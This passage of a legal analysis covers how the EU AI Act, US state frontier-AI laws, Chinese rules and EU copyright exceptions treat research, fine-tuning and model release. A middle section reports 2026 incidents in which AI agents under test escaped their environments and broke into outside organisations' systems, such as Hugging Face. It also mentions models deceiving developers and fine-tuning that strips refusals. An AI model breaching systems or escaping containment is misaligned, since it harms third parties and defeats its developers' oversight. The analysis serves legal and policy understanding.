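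To qualify, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. That information must at least describe the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a system. A licence that permits only research use, which academics may choose out of caution, does not qualify.

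The provider must not monetise the model either. In the European Commission's view, offering a licence that is free for academics but paid for companies is monetisation, and so is hosting the model only on the provider's own website and showing advertisements there. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model works fully without it. A university could therefore lose the exception if its spin-off sells commercial licences to the same model.

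None of this relief applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, whatever licence they choose.

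### Fine-tuned models and the one-third rule

Most academic groups download a large model and fine-tune it rather than train one from scratch. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another organisation's model as a provider only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than one third of the computation used to train the original. This avoids giving thousands of small projects duties designed for large developers, which would happen if every fine-tuned version made its author a provider.

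Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. A university group then fine-tunes it on 3 million tokens, perhaps 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | original training ÷ 3 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 32 billion × 3 million | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

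The fine-tuning uses about two million times less computation than the threshold. If the group went through its examples ten times, it would still use about 200,000 times less. The group could have compared the tokens directly, because the number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The threshold is a third of 18 trillion tokens, or 6 trillion, and the group used 3 million. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have treated large and small models differently.

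Developers do not always disclose how much data they used. If the group cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, it should instead use a limit of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk. The lower limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still more than 50,000 times what the group used.

A project could exceed the limit by continuing a model's general training on a very large amount of new text, for instance to teach it another language. For a model originally trained on 3 trillion tokens, this would take more than 1 trillion new tokens. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. A group that did reach it would have to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the group would also take on the much heavier duties that apply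 to such models.

Wernick and Meding do not take the one-third rule into account, and it greatly reduces the practical reach of their argument. Under the Commission's approach, the university group that fine-tunes a language model for an experiment and posts the weights is almost certainly not the provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not its work is commercial. The problem remains for groups that train large models themselves. It also remains for anyone who builds a high-risk or prohibited system, because the rule applies only to the duties for general-purpose models. A recruitment demo can be high-risk even if its makers fine-tuned the model behind it only briefly.

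The limit measures only computation, but a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically, for example by removing its refusals. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. Someone who stripped the safeguards from one of the most capable open models might therefore arguably meet the test with very little computation. However, under the European Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation. A regulator would find it hard to pursue a university that had relied on the FAQ and stayed at a millionth of the limit.

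## Tests that reach the outside world

A research project can lose its exemption before anyone releases anything. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a launch, but its last sentence excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind. In July 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got into outside organisations' computer systems. The European Commission has been questioning both companies since, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to what happened.

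### Planned trials

Under Article 3(57) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces, a developer tests a system in real-world conditions when it tries the system out for a limited time, on the task it was built for, and not in a laboratory or simulation. The test must aim to gather reliable data and check the system against the Act's requirements. For example, a hospital might try out an unfinished system for sorting emergency patients on real arrivals. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the developer meets the conditions in Article 60 or those for regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programmes supervised by authorities.

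Article 60 applies to high-risk systems that are not yet on the market or in service. The developer must:

- submit a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval (30 days without an answer counts as approval, unless national law rules that out);
- register the test;
- be based in the EU or appoint a representative there;
- finish within six months, or twelve if it explains to the authority why it needs longer;
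- obtain the informed consent of the people involved, with an exception for some police tests, and let them withdraw at any time;
- have qualified staff oversee the test, and make sure that people can reverse or disregard what the system recommends.

Authorities can inspect the test without notice. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend or end the test. It is also liable under ordinary liability law for any damage.

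The July 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to AI covered by certain EU product laws. Under the new *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), member states may adopt their own testing frameworks, with most of the same safeguards, for a further group of products, including vehicles.

Some university groups may not need to meet the conditions for real-world testing. The sentence on such testing limits only Article 2(8), so a system that researchers built and use solely for science is arguably still exempt under Article 2(6) even when they test it outside the lab. The conditions matter more to a group testing a prototype with a company that hopes to sell it.

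### The 2026 incidents and the Commission's inquiries

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing agents, OpenAI's models breached the hosting platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Google reported a similar case in September, when a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

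The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it first used them later that month to demand information from leading developers about security and copyright. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

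In November, the Commission asked a second round of questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had replied by November 24. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this the next day but would not disclose the number of incidents, according to 黃 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

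On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. As of December 6, the Commission had not found either company in breach of the Act.

### Whether the exemption survives an escape

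Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He was speaking to Euronews for *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes at length. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. The Act's definitions support this. A system goes into service only for its intended purpose, and these agents were not intended to break into a stranger's computers. They were not placed on the market either, since nobody supplied Hugging Face with anything.

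The sentence on real-world testing makes "very clearly" too strong, though. A test that reaches live systems has left the laboratory, so it meets that part of the definition in Article 3(57), but the other parts are much harder to meet. The companies did not set out to gather data from outside organisations, and a test of what a model can do is not a check on whether it complies with the Act. Under the current definition, then, an accident is probably not a real-world test. This is awkward, because a company that plans a trial on the public needs approval for it, while a company whose laboratory test goes wrong does not. But the definition depends on what the tester intended, and a court would have to stretch it to avoid that result.

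Article 2(8) also requires exempt research to comply with other EU law. This reads more naturally as a reminder that other laws still apply than as a condition of the exemption, but if it is a condition, a test that broke computer-crime law might lose the exemption. Such laws apply outside Europe too. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says the case has no merit.

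Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the companies had breached a duty. Article 60 sets conditions for tests of high-risk systems, but a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful. The duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the model has been placed on the market.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different theory, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

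The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not fit the current text well. Laboratories that handle viruses have legal duties to contain them from the start, so an escape can show that they failed to meet those duties. Article 2(8) contains no condition about containment. The Act also does not apply to everything that affects the EU market. It can apply to a foreign system when people use its output in the EU, but the victim of a break-in is not really using the intruder's output. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. On that view, a test does not count as a release just because it harms a third party.

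### Duties across a model's lifecycle

The Commission also takes the broader position that providers of advanced models have duties even if no model escapes. It told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that they must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which it considers to begin with the main training run.

Parts of the Act support the view that some activity before launch matters. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from developing a model as well as from marketing or using it. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and they may learn this during training.

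However, a developer that abandons a model after training never places it on the market, so it never becomes the model's provider. Article 2(8) exempts the work it did. One way to reconcile the provisions is to treat the early duties as conditional on a later release. A company that launches a model would then have to show that it had managed the risks since the start of training, and the Commission could penalise it if it had not. Under that reading, the Commission could act over tests of models that later went on sale, but not over tests of models that the company kept to itself.

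According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the inquiry described another theory to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stated that way, the theory conflicts with the research exemption in Article 2(8). It is much stronger for models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in the EU, and the duty to assess systemic risk continues after launch. If an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment, the developer has good reason to ask whether a similar model already in use by customers could do the same. Failing to ask would be a breach concerning the released model, and the exempt test would only be evidence of that breach.

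The Commission's November questions about changes to risk assessment fit this theory. So does the industry code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Soares reports that it commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Still, the Commission would have to connect the incident to a particular released model. A company could reply that the released model was less capable than the one tested, or had safeguards that the company switched off for the test.

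The duty to report serious incidents raises the same difficulty. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package site. Soares treats the Act as having required a report on that incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more cautious, because the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach does not show that the Act required one, since a company may report out of caution.

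The remedies also suit released models better. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, which achieves little if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit would like regulators to specify the precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

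### Models that never leave the company

The hardest case is a model that its developer uses but does not plan to release. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes this and argues that companies cannot assume their in-house models fall outside the Act. Andrš considers the issue especially important because companies increasingly use AI to develop more AI, much of it internally.

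Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the case in more detail, along the same lines as Pistillo. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It accepts that the question is open but identifies four ways in which the Act might apply to a system that only its developer uses:

- The developer puts the system into service for its own use in the EU.
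- The developer places the system on the market by using it in its own business there.
- Employees in the EU use the system, which makes the company a deployer.
- The system runs abroad, but employees in the EU use its output.

The argument from "putting into service" is the best of these, because the definition expressly includes a maker's own use. It is hard to argue that a company places a system on the market when nobody outside the company can obtain it. Most of the arguments also need some connection with Europe. The Act would be very hard to apply if a developer ran a system only in California and only Californian staff saw the results. A company with engineers in Dublin or Paris would find it harder to keep an internal tool out of the EU.

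All four arguments concern AI systems, but the risk duties for general-purpose models apply only once a model is on the market. Apollo Research addresses this gap by citing recital 97, which counts building a model into a system in service as market placement. It argues that most internal uses involve such a system, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. But Pistillo's objection to recital 109, that a recital cannot override an article, applies here too, because the definition of market placement in the Act's articles requires supply on the EU market.

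The recital's exception for purely internal processes may not apply in the cases that worry the Commission. A model that does much of the research for a company's next product might be too essential to that product to qualify, and a break-in that exposed personal data would affect people's rights. But a company would object that it cannot judge in advance whether an accident will affect anyone.

The developer's remaining defence is that the model served only scientific research. Article 2(6) exempts such models even after they go into service. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly, borrowing its definition of scientific research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions, at laboratory scale, and does not aim to develop a product. Apollo Research's examples include model organisms and models built to study the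 inner workings of neural networks, and it says the Commission might also accept very large projects comparable to those at CERN. This definition would give the exemption something like the containment condition that Article 2(8) lacks. But neither the Act nor the Commission has adopted it, and a model could serve a purely scientific purpose even if its makers contained it badly.

OpenAI's phrase "research model" is too vague to establish which of these rules would apply. It could mean a model that researchers were still testing, one that they used to study how models behave, or one that helped engineers build products. Article 2(8) covers the first, and Article 2(6) may cover the second. The case for either exemption is weakest for the third. One model can easily serve all three purposes in the same week.

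If internal use counts as putting a system into service, Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not cover tests that staff run after they have started using the system for its intended purpose. Two identical tests could then differ in legal status because one company's engineers began using the system a month earlier. A regulator would have to work out when that use began from the company's own records. California's SB 53 avoids some of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

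## What counts as deploying a model in American and Chinese law

SB 53 is one of three American state laws on the AI models that take the most computation to train. The other two, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, copy most of its definitions. Under these laws, a developer's main publication duty begins when it "deploys" a model, and giving the model to a single outsider for free can count as deploying it. Placing a model on the EU market, by contrast, requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

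### The shared definition

Under *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, alter or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Public demos, API access, gated weights and open weights can all count as deployment. Releasing a paper, a dataset or a collection of attack prompts does not, because none of them is a model.

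A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. "Foundation model" means roughly what "general-purpose AI model" means in the EU. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other material changes.

All three laws make an exception for giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of" developing or evaluating it. This test is easier to satisfy than the "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6) of the AI Act. Giving a model to an evaluator who also wants to publish a paper or win new clients still does not count as deploying it. The exception does not limit the number of recipients or require them to keep the model secure.

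To be exempt, research must be about the model itself. A developer that lends an unreleased model to biologists so they can design proteins has probably deployed it, because the biologists are using the model rather than studying it. Early trials with customers are harder to classify. The developer wants feedback to help develop the model, but it also wants sales, and a regulator would have to decide which aim was primary.

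SB 315, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds "researching" to the exception. This helps academics who study, for example, how a model stores facts, which is not development and may not be evaluation. An earlier Illinois bill was stricter in another respect, since it would have counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except as reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate models.

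### New York's exemption for universities

Only New York explicitly exempts universities. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's but kept an academic exemption. Under section 1426 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. The codified version on the Legislature's website takes effect on January 1, 2027.

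The exemption does not mention release, so a case in New York could depend on whether posting weights is part of research, a question Wernick and Meding raised about the AI Act. A university that posts weights alongside a paper has a good argument that it is still doing academic research. Its argument would be much weaker if it licensed the same model to a chain of clinics.

The exemption also protects only institutions in New York State, although the law covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates there. A university in Massachusetts would have to rely on its model being too small for the law to cover, and a company that trains a model jointly with a New York university would still have its own duties under the law. Empire AI, a computing partnership of New York research institutions, is exempt whether or not its work is research.

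Public universities may have a further argument in New York and Illinois. Both laws apply to developers who are "persons", and both definitions of a person end with "any other nongovernmental organization". This suggests that the laws don't cover government bodies, perhaps including state universities.

### Size in place of a research exemption

California and Illinois have no general research exemption. Academic projects there avoid the duties because their models are trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a thousand times its indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

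Most academic work uses far less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, which can be estimated as 6 × weights × tokens. A research collaboration trained BLOOM's 176 billion weights on about 366 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ with a model of that size would have required about 95 trillion tokens.

The cost is just as far out of reach. Suppose that one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training and rents for $2 an hour:

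10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

That would cost about $140 million. A university group with 64 such chips would need more than 120 years. Newer chips lower the cost, but it is still far more than an ordinary research grant would cover. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a training cost of $100 million as part of its test from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

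Each state law also places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", defined as developers whose annual gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computation and switched to revenue in the amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

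The revenue threshold is a poor substitute for a research exemption. Big American research universities can take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the definition includes income unrelated to AI. If one of them in California trained a frontier model, it could have the same duties as a large technology company. A company that spends billions of investors' money on research but sells nothing would stay below the threshold. The computation threshold does protect universities, but it will protect them less as computing gets cheaper unless lawmakers raise it. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions, taking academics' views into account.

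For now, only companies able to train at this scale make releases that count as deployment. Releasing an academic model of ordinary size does not count, even if its makers post the weights without conditions and the model behaves dangerously. California's lawmakers acknowledged this limit in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this might require more legislation.

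### Duties before and at deployment

A developer can fall under the California and New York laws without deploying anything, because it becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. This avoids a problem in the AI Act, under which a company may never become the provider of a model it keeps to itself.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
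|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large developers | At the same time |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Before any deployment; in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule |
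| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| File a disclosure statement | Large developers in New York and Illinois | Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there |
| Get an annual independent audit | Large developers in Illinois | From 2028 |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card, the descriptive page that researchers often publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the version for developers below $500 million as less stringent. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for failing to publish documents or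 report incidents apply only to large developers.

The safety framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. A large developer must describe how it reviews its safety measures before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

Incident reporting covers unreleased models too, but the definitions are narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would therefore probably not have been reportable as a loss of control. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable without any injury if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers excluded deception during an evaluation designed to elicit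 it, so researchers who provoke a model into lying in such an evaluation do not have to report it.

### Four releases

Suppose a company's research arm posts the weights of a model it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Posting them counts as deployment, even if the staff are scientists and the company charges nothing. In Illinois, the company could argue that its main purpose was to let outsiders research the model, but that is hard to defend when anyone may download the weights for any use. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it posts the weights. If the research arm is a separate legal entity under the company's control, the parent's revenue still counts towards the $500 million threshold. If the same team had trained its model with 10²⁴ FLOP, it could have posted the weights without any of these duties, however large its parent.

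The answer is less clear if customers could already use the large model through an API. The company has to publish another report only for a "substantially modified version", and the weights it would release are the ones already running on its servers. The natural reading is that it can make the model permanently available to everyone without a new report.

Lawmakers wrote the exception for developers that give outside evaluators early access. Giving this access is not deployment, whether the evaluator gets API access or a full copy of the weights. The evaluator is also not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a model. A large developer must later disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments. The exception defines the developer's duties but does not protect the evaluator from being sued or losing access.

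If a university fine-tunes a frontier open-weight model, its version is probably still a frontier model, because the FLOP count includes the original training run. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* interprets the threshold the same way. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computation to train the model. A group that uses 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for fine-tuning has used less than a hundred-millionth of that amount, so it can post its version without a transparency report. In New York, it may also have the academic exemption.

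Illinois's definition leaves out California's words about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the technical specifications, and those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run. Read very literally, the definition could make everyone who fine-tunes such a model a frontier developer. A court would probably avoid that result, since "computing power" more naturally refers to what the person uses, but California's version is clearer.

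The California wording also leaves a gap when one company further trains another's model. If the first company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning.

Finally, the evaluator might pass its copy on. If it gives the weights to another laboratory to help with the testing, the exception probably still applies. If it posts them online, it has made a frontier model available to third parties, but the duties bind only frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host models that others developed. The original developer can argue that it shared the model only for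 evaluation. The weights could then be public even though no one had to publish a transparency report.

The developer might still be in breach if it neglected the security measures in its framework, which must address unauthorised transfers by outsiders. It would also struggle to rely on the exception if it had known about the evaluator's plan, because evaluation might then no longer look like the main purpose. In practice, the developer has to use its contract with the evaluator to prevent this kind of release.

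### Bills before Congress

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would close some of these gaps. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September.

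The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows California's definition of "deploy", including the exception for developing or evaluating a model, but adds a link to interstate or foreign commerce. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that moved from an API to open weights could therefore need a new transparency report. Loss of control and theft of weights would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt.

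The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no research exemption. The bill again relies on size, but its test for large developers suits universities better. A developer would count as large only if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a rich university with a modest AI budget would not qualify. However, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer was large.

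The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill displaced the RAISE Act, it would remove both the Act's duties and the express exemption from them for New York's universities.

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass a bill creating shutdown powers over frontier AI before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

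### China's public-service test

China's 2023 rules on generative AI have an explicit research exemption and no computation threshold. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutions and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology without offering such a service to the public.

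PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reports that the draft measures covered anyone who developed and used generative AI products to serve the public, directly or indirectly. The final version dropped the reference to development, covered only direct services and added the exemption.

A company may therefore develop a commercial product under the exemption until it offers the product to the public, much as it may under Article 2(8) of the AI Act. A university's free demo probably counts as a public service if anyone in mainland China can use it, however small the model, but early access for an evaluator does not. Posting weights is less likely to count, because the people who download them run the model themselves and any service they offer is their own. The change from indirect to direct services supports this reading.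 A Chinese research group may have more duties for a small demo it can switch off than for weights it can never recall, whereas the American state laws treat both as deployment if the model is large enough.

China's labelling requirements for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. They apply to online services covered by the 2023 measures or two earlier sets of rules, so a research group with a public demo may have to label the demo's output. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to supporting basic AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but they do not replace the public-service test.

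## Copyright exceptions for research and the release of what they produce

Assembling training data involves copying other people's texts or pictures, so a group may need a copyright exemption long before it has a model to release. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations".

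| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Which works | Those to which the researchers have lawful access | Those that are lawfully accessible |
| Whether the owner can opt out | No, and a contract cannot override the exception | Yes, in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice for online works |
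| How long copies may be kept | As long as research needs them, including for checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

A research organisation can be a university, an institute or any other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. It may otherwise work with a company, and the company may carry out the mining.

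Neither article mentions sharing. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, points out that the exceptions do not extend to passing on the copies or communicating the results. Publishing results can still be lawful, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts or statistics extracted from it. A linguist therefore needs no exception to publish word frequencies, but a group that posts the 10,000 news articles on which it trained a classifier is distributing copies, which its right to mine them does not cover.

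Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3, is slightly more permissive. It lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint research or the quality check ends. Researchers can therefore offer a form of gated access but not a public download.

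### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued the German non-profit association LAION over one photograph. In the second half of 2021, LAION was building LAION-5B, a free public table of 5.85 billion links to online images, with a description of each. It took links and descriptions from an existing dataset, downloaded the images and used software to discard those that matched their descriptions poorly. It recorded only the links and descriptions of the rest, so the dataset contains no images. One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by bots.

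The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on September 27, 2024, on the ground that section 60d permitted LAION's copying (shortened English translation in Pesch, 2025). The court accepted that the download was a copy made without consent. It rejected the exception for temporary copies because LAION had deliberately obtained the file to analyse it. It also doubted that section 44b, the German version of Article 4, applied, because it was inclined to regard the agency's plain-language ban as machine-readable.

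The court had no EU definition of scientific research to apply, so it took the term to mean the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. Compiling a dataset may not itself produce knowledge, but the court thought it enough that the work was aimed at later discoveries. It inferred this aim from LAION's release of the dataset free of charge, which allowed researchers to use it. Kneschke objected that companies used it too. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on it, according to The Global Legal Post's *‘Surprise’ ruling in Germany as court sides with AI outfit*. The court considered commercial use irrelevant because "the research of commercial companies is still research", even if companies cannot claim the exception themselves.

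Free publication also showed that LAION's purpose was non-commercial. Kneschke had not shown that the dataset helped LAION develop a commercial product, and AI companies' activities did not count as LAION's just because some of its members did paid work for them. He also alleged that one company had influenced LAION by financing the dataset and filling important positions with its employees. Kneschke had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access, and the court found his allegation unsubstantiated.

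The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both exceptions. The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out because it was not machine-readable at the time of the download. The judges classed the creation of the dataset as applied research, and it did not matter that companies could use the dataset, because none had a decisive influence on LAION. A summary by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), adds that LAION's open-source approach inherently involves making the dataset available to everyone, including commercial providers.

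Both courts ruled only on the copying of a photograph to compare it with its description. They did not decide whether training a model is text and data mining. They also did not have to decide whether researchers may publish the copies they make, because LAION had published only links. Free release helped LAION prove its research purpose, whereas it has nearly the opposite effect under the AI Act, but this does not amount to a ruling that the exception covers release. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, describes the appeal court as assessing the dataset's creation and publication together, but the court's press release mentions only creation.

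Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026. Thomas Koch, the presiding judge, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not any later training (AFP, in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*). He added that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected the court to refer questions, including on the research exception. The decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

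### Whether weights contain copies

Unlike a table of links, a trained model can sometimes reproduce a photograph. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that models can produce exact training content when prompted, even though they do not store text or images as a hard drive does. This is known as memorisation.

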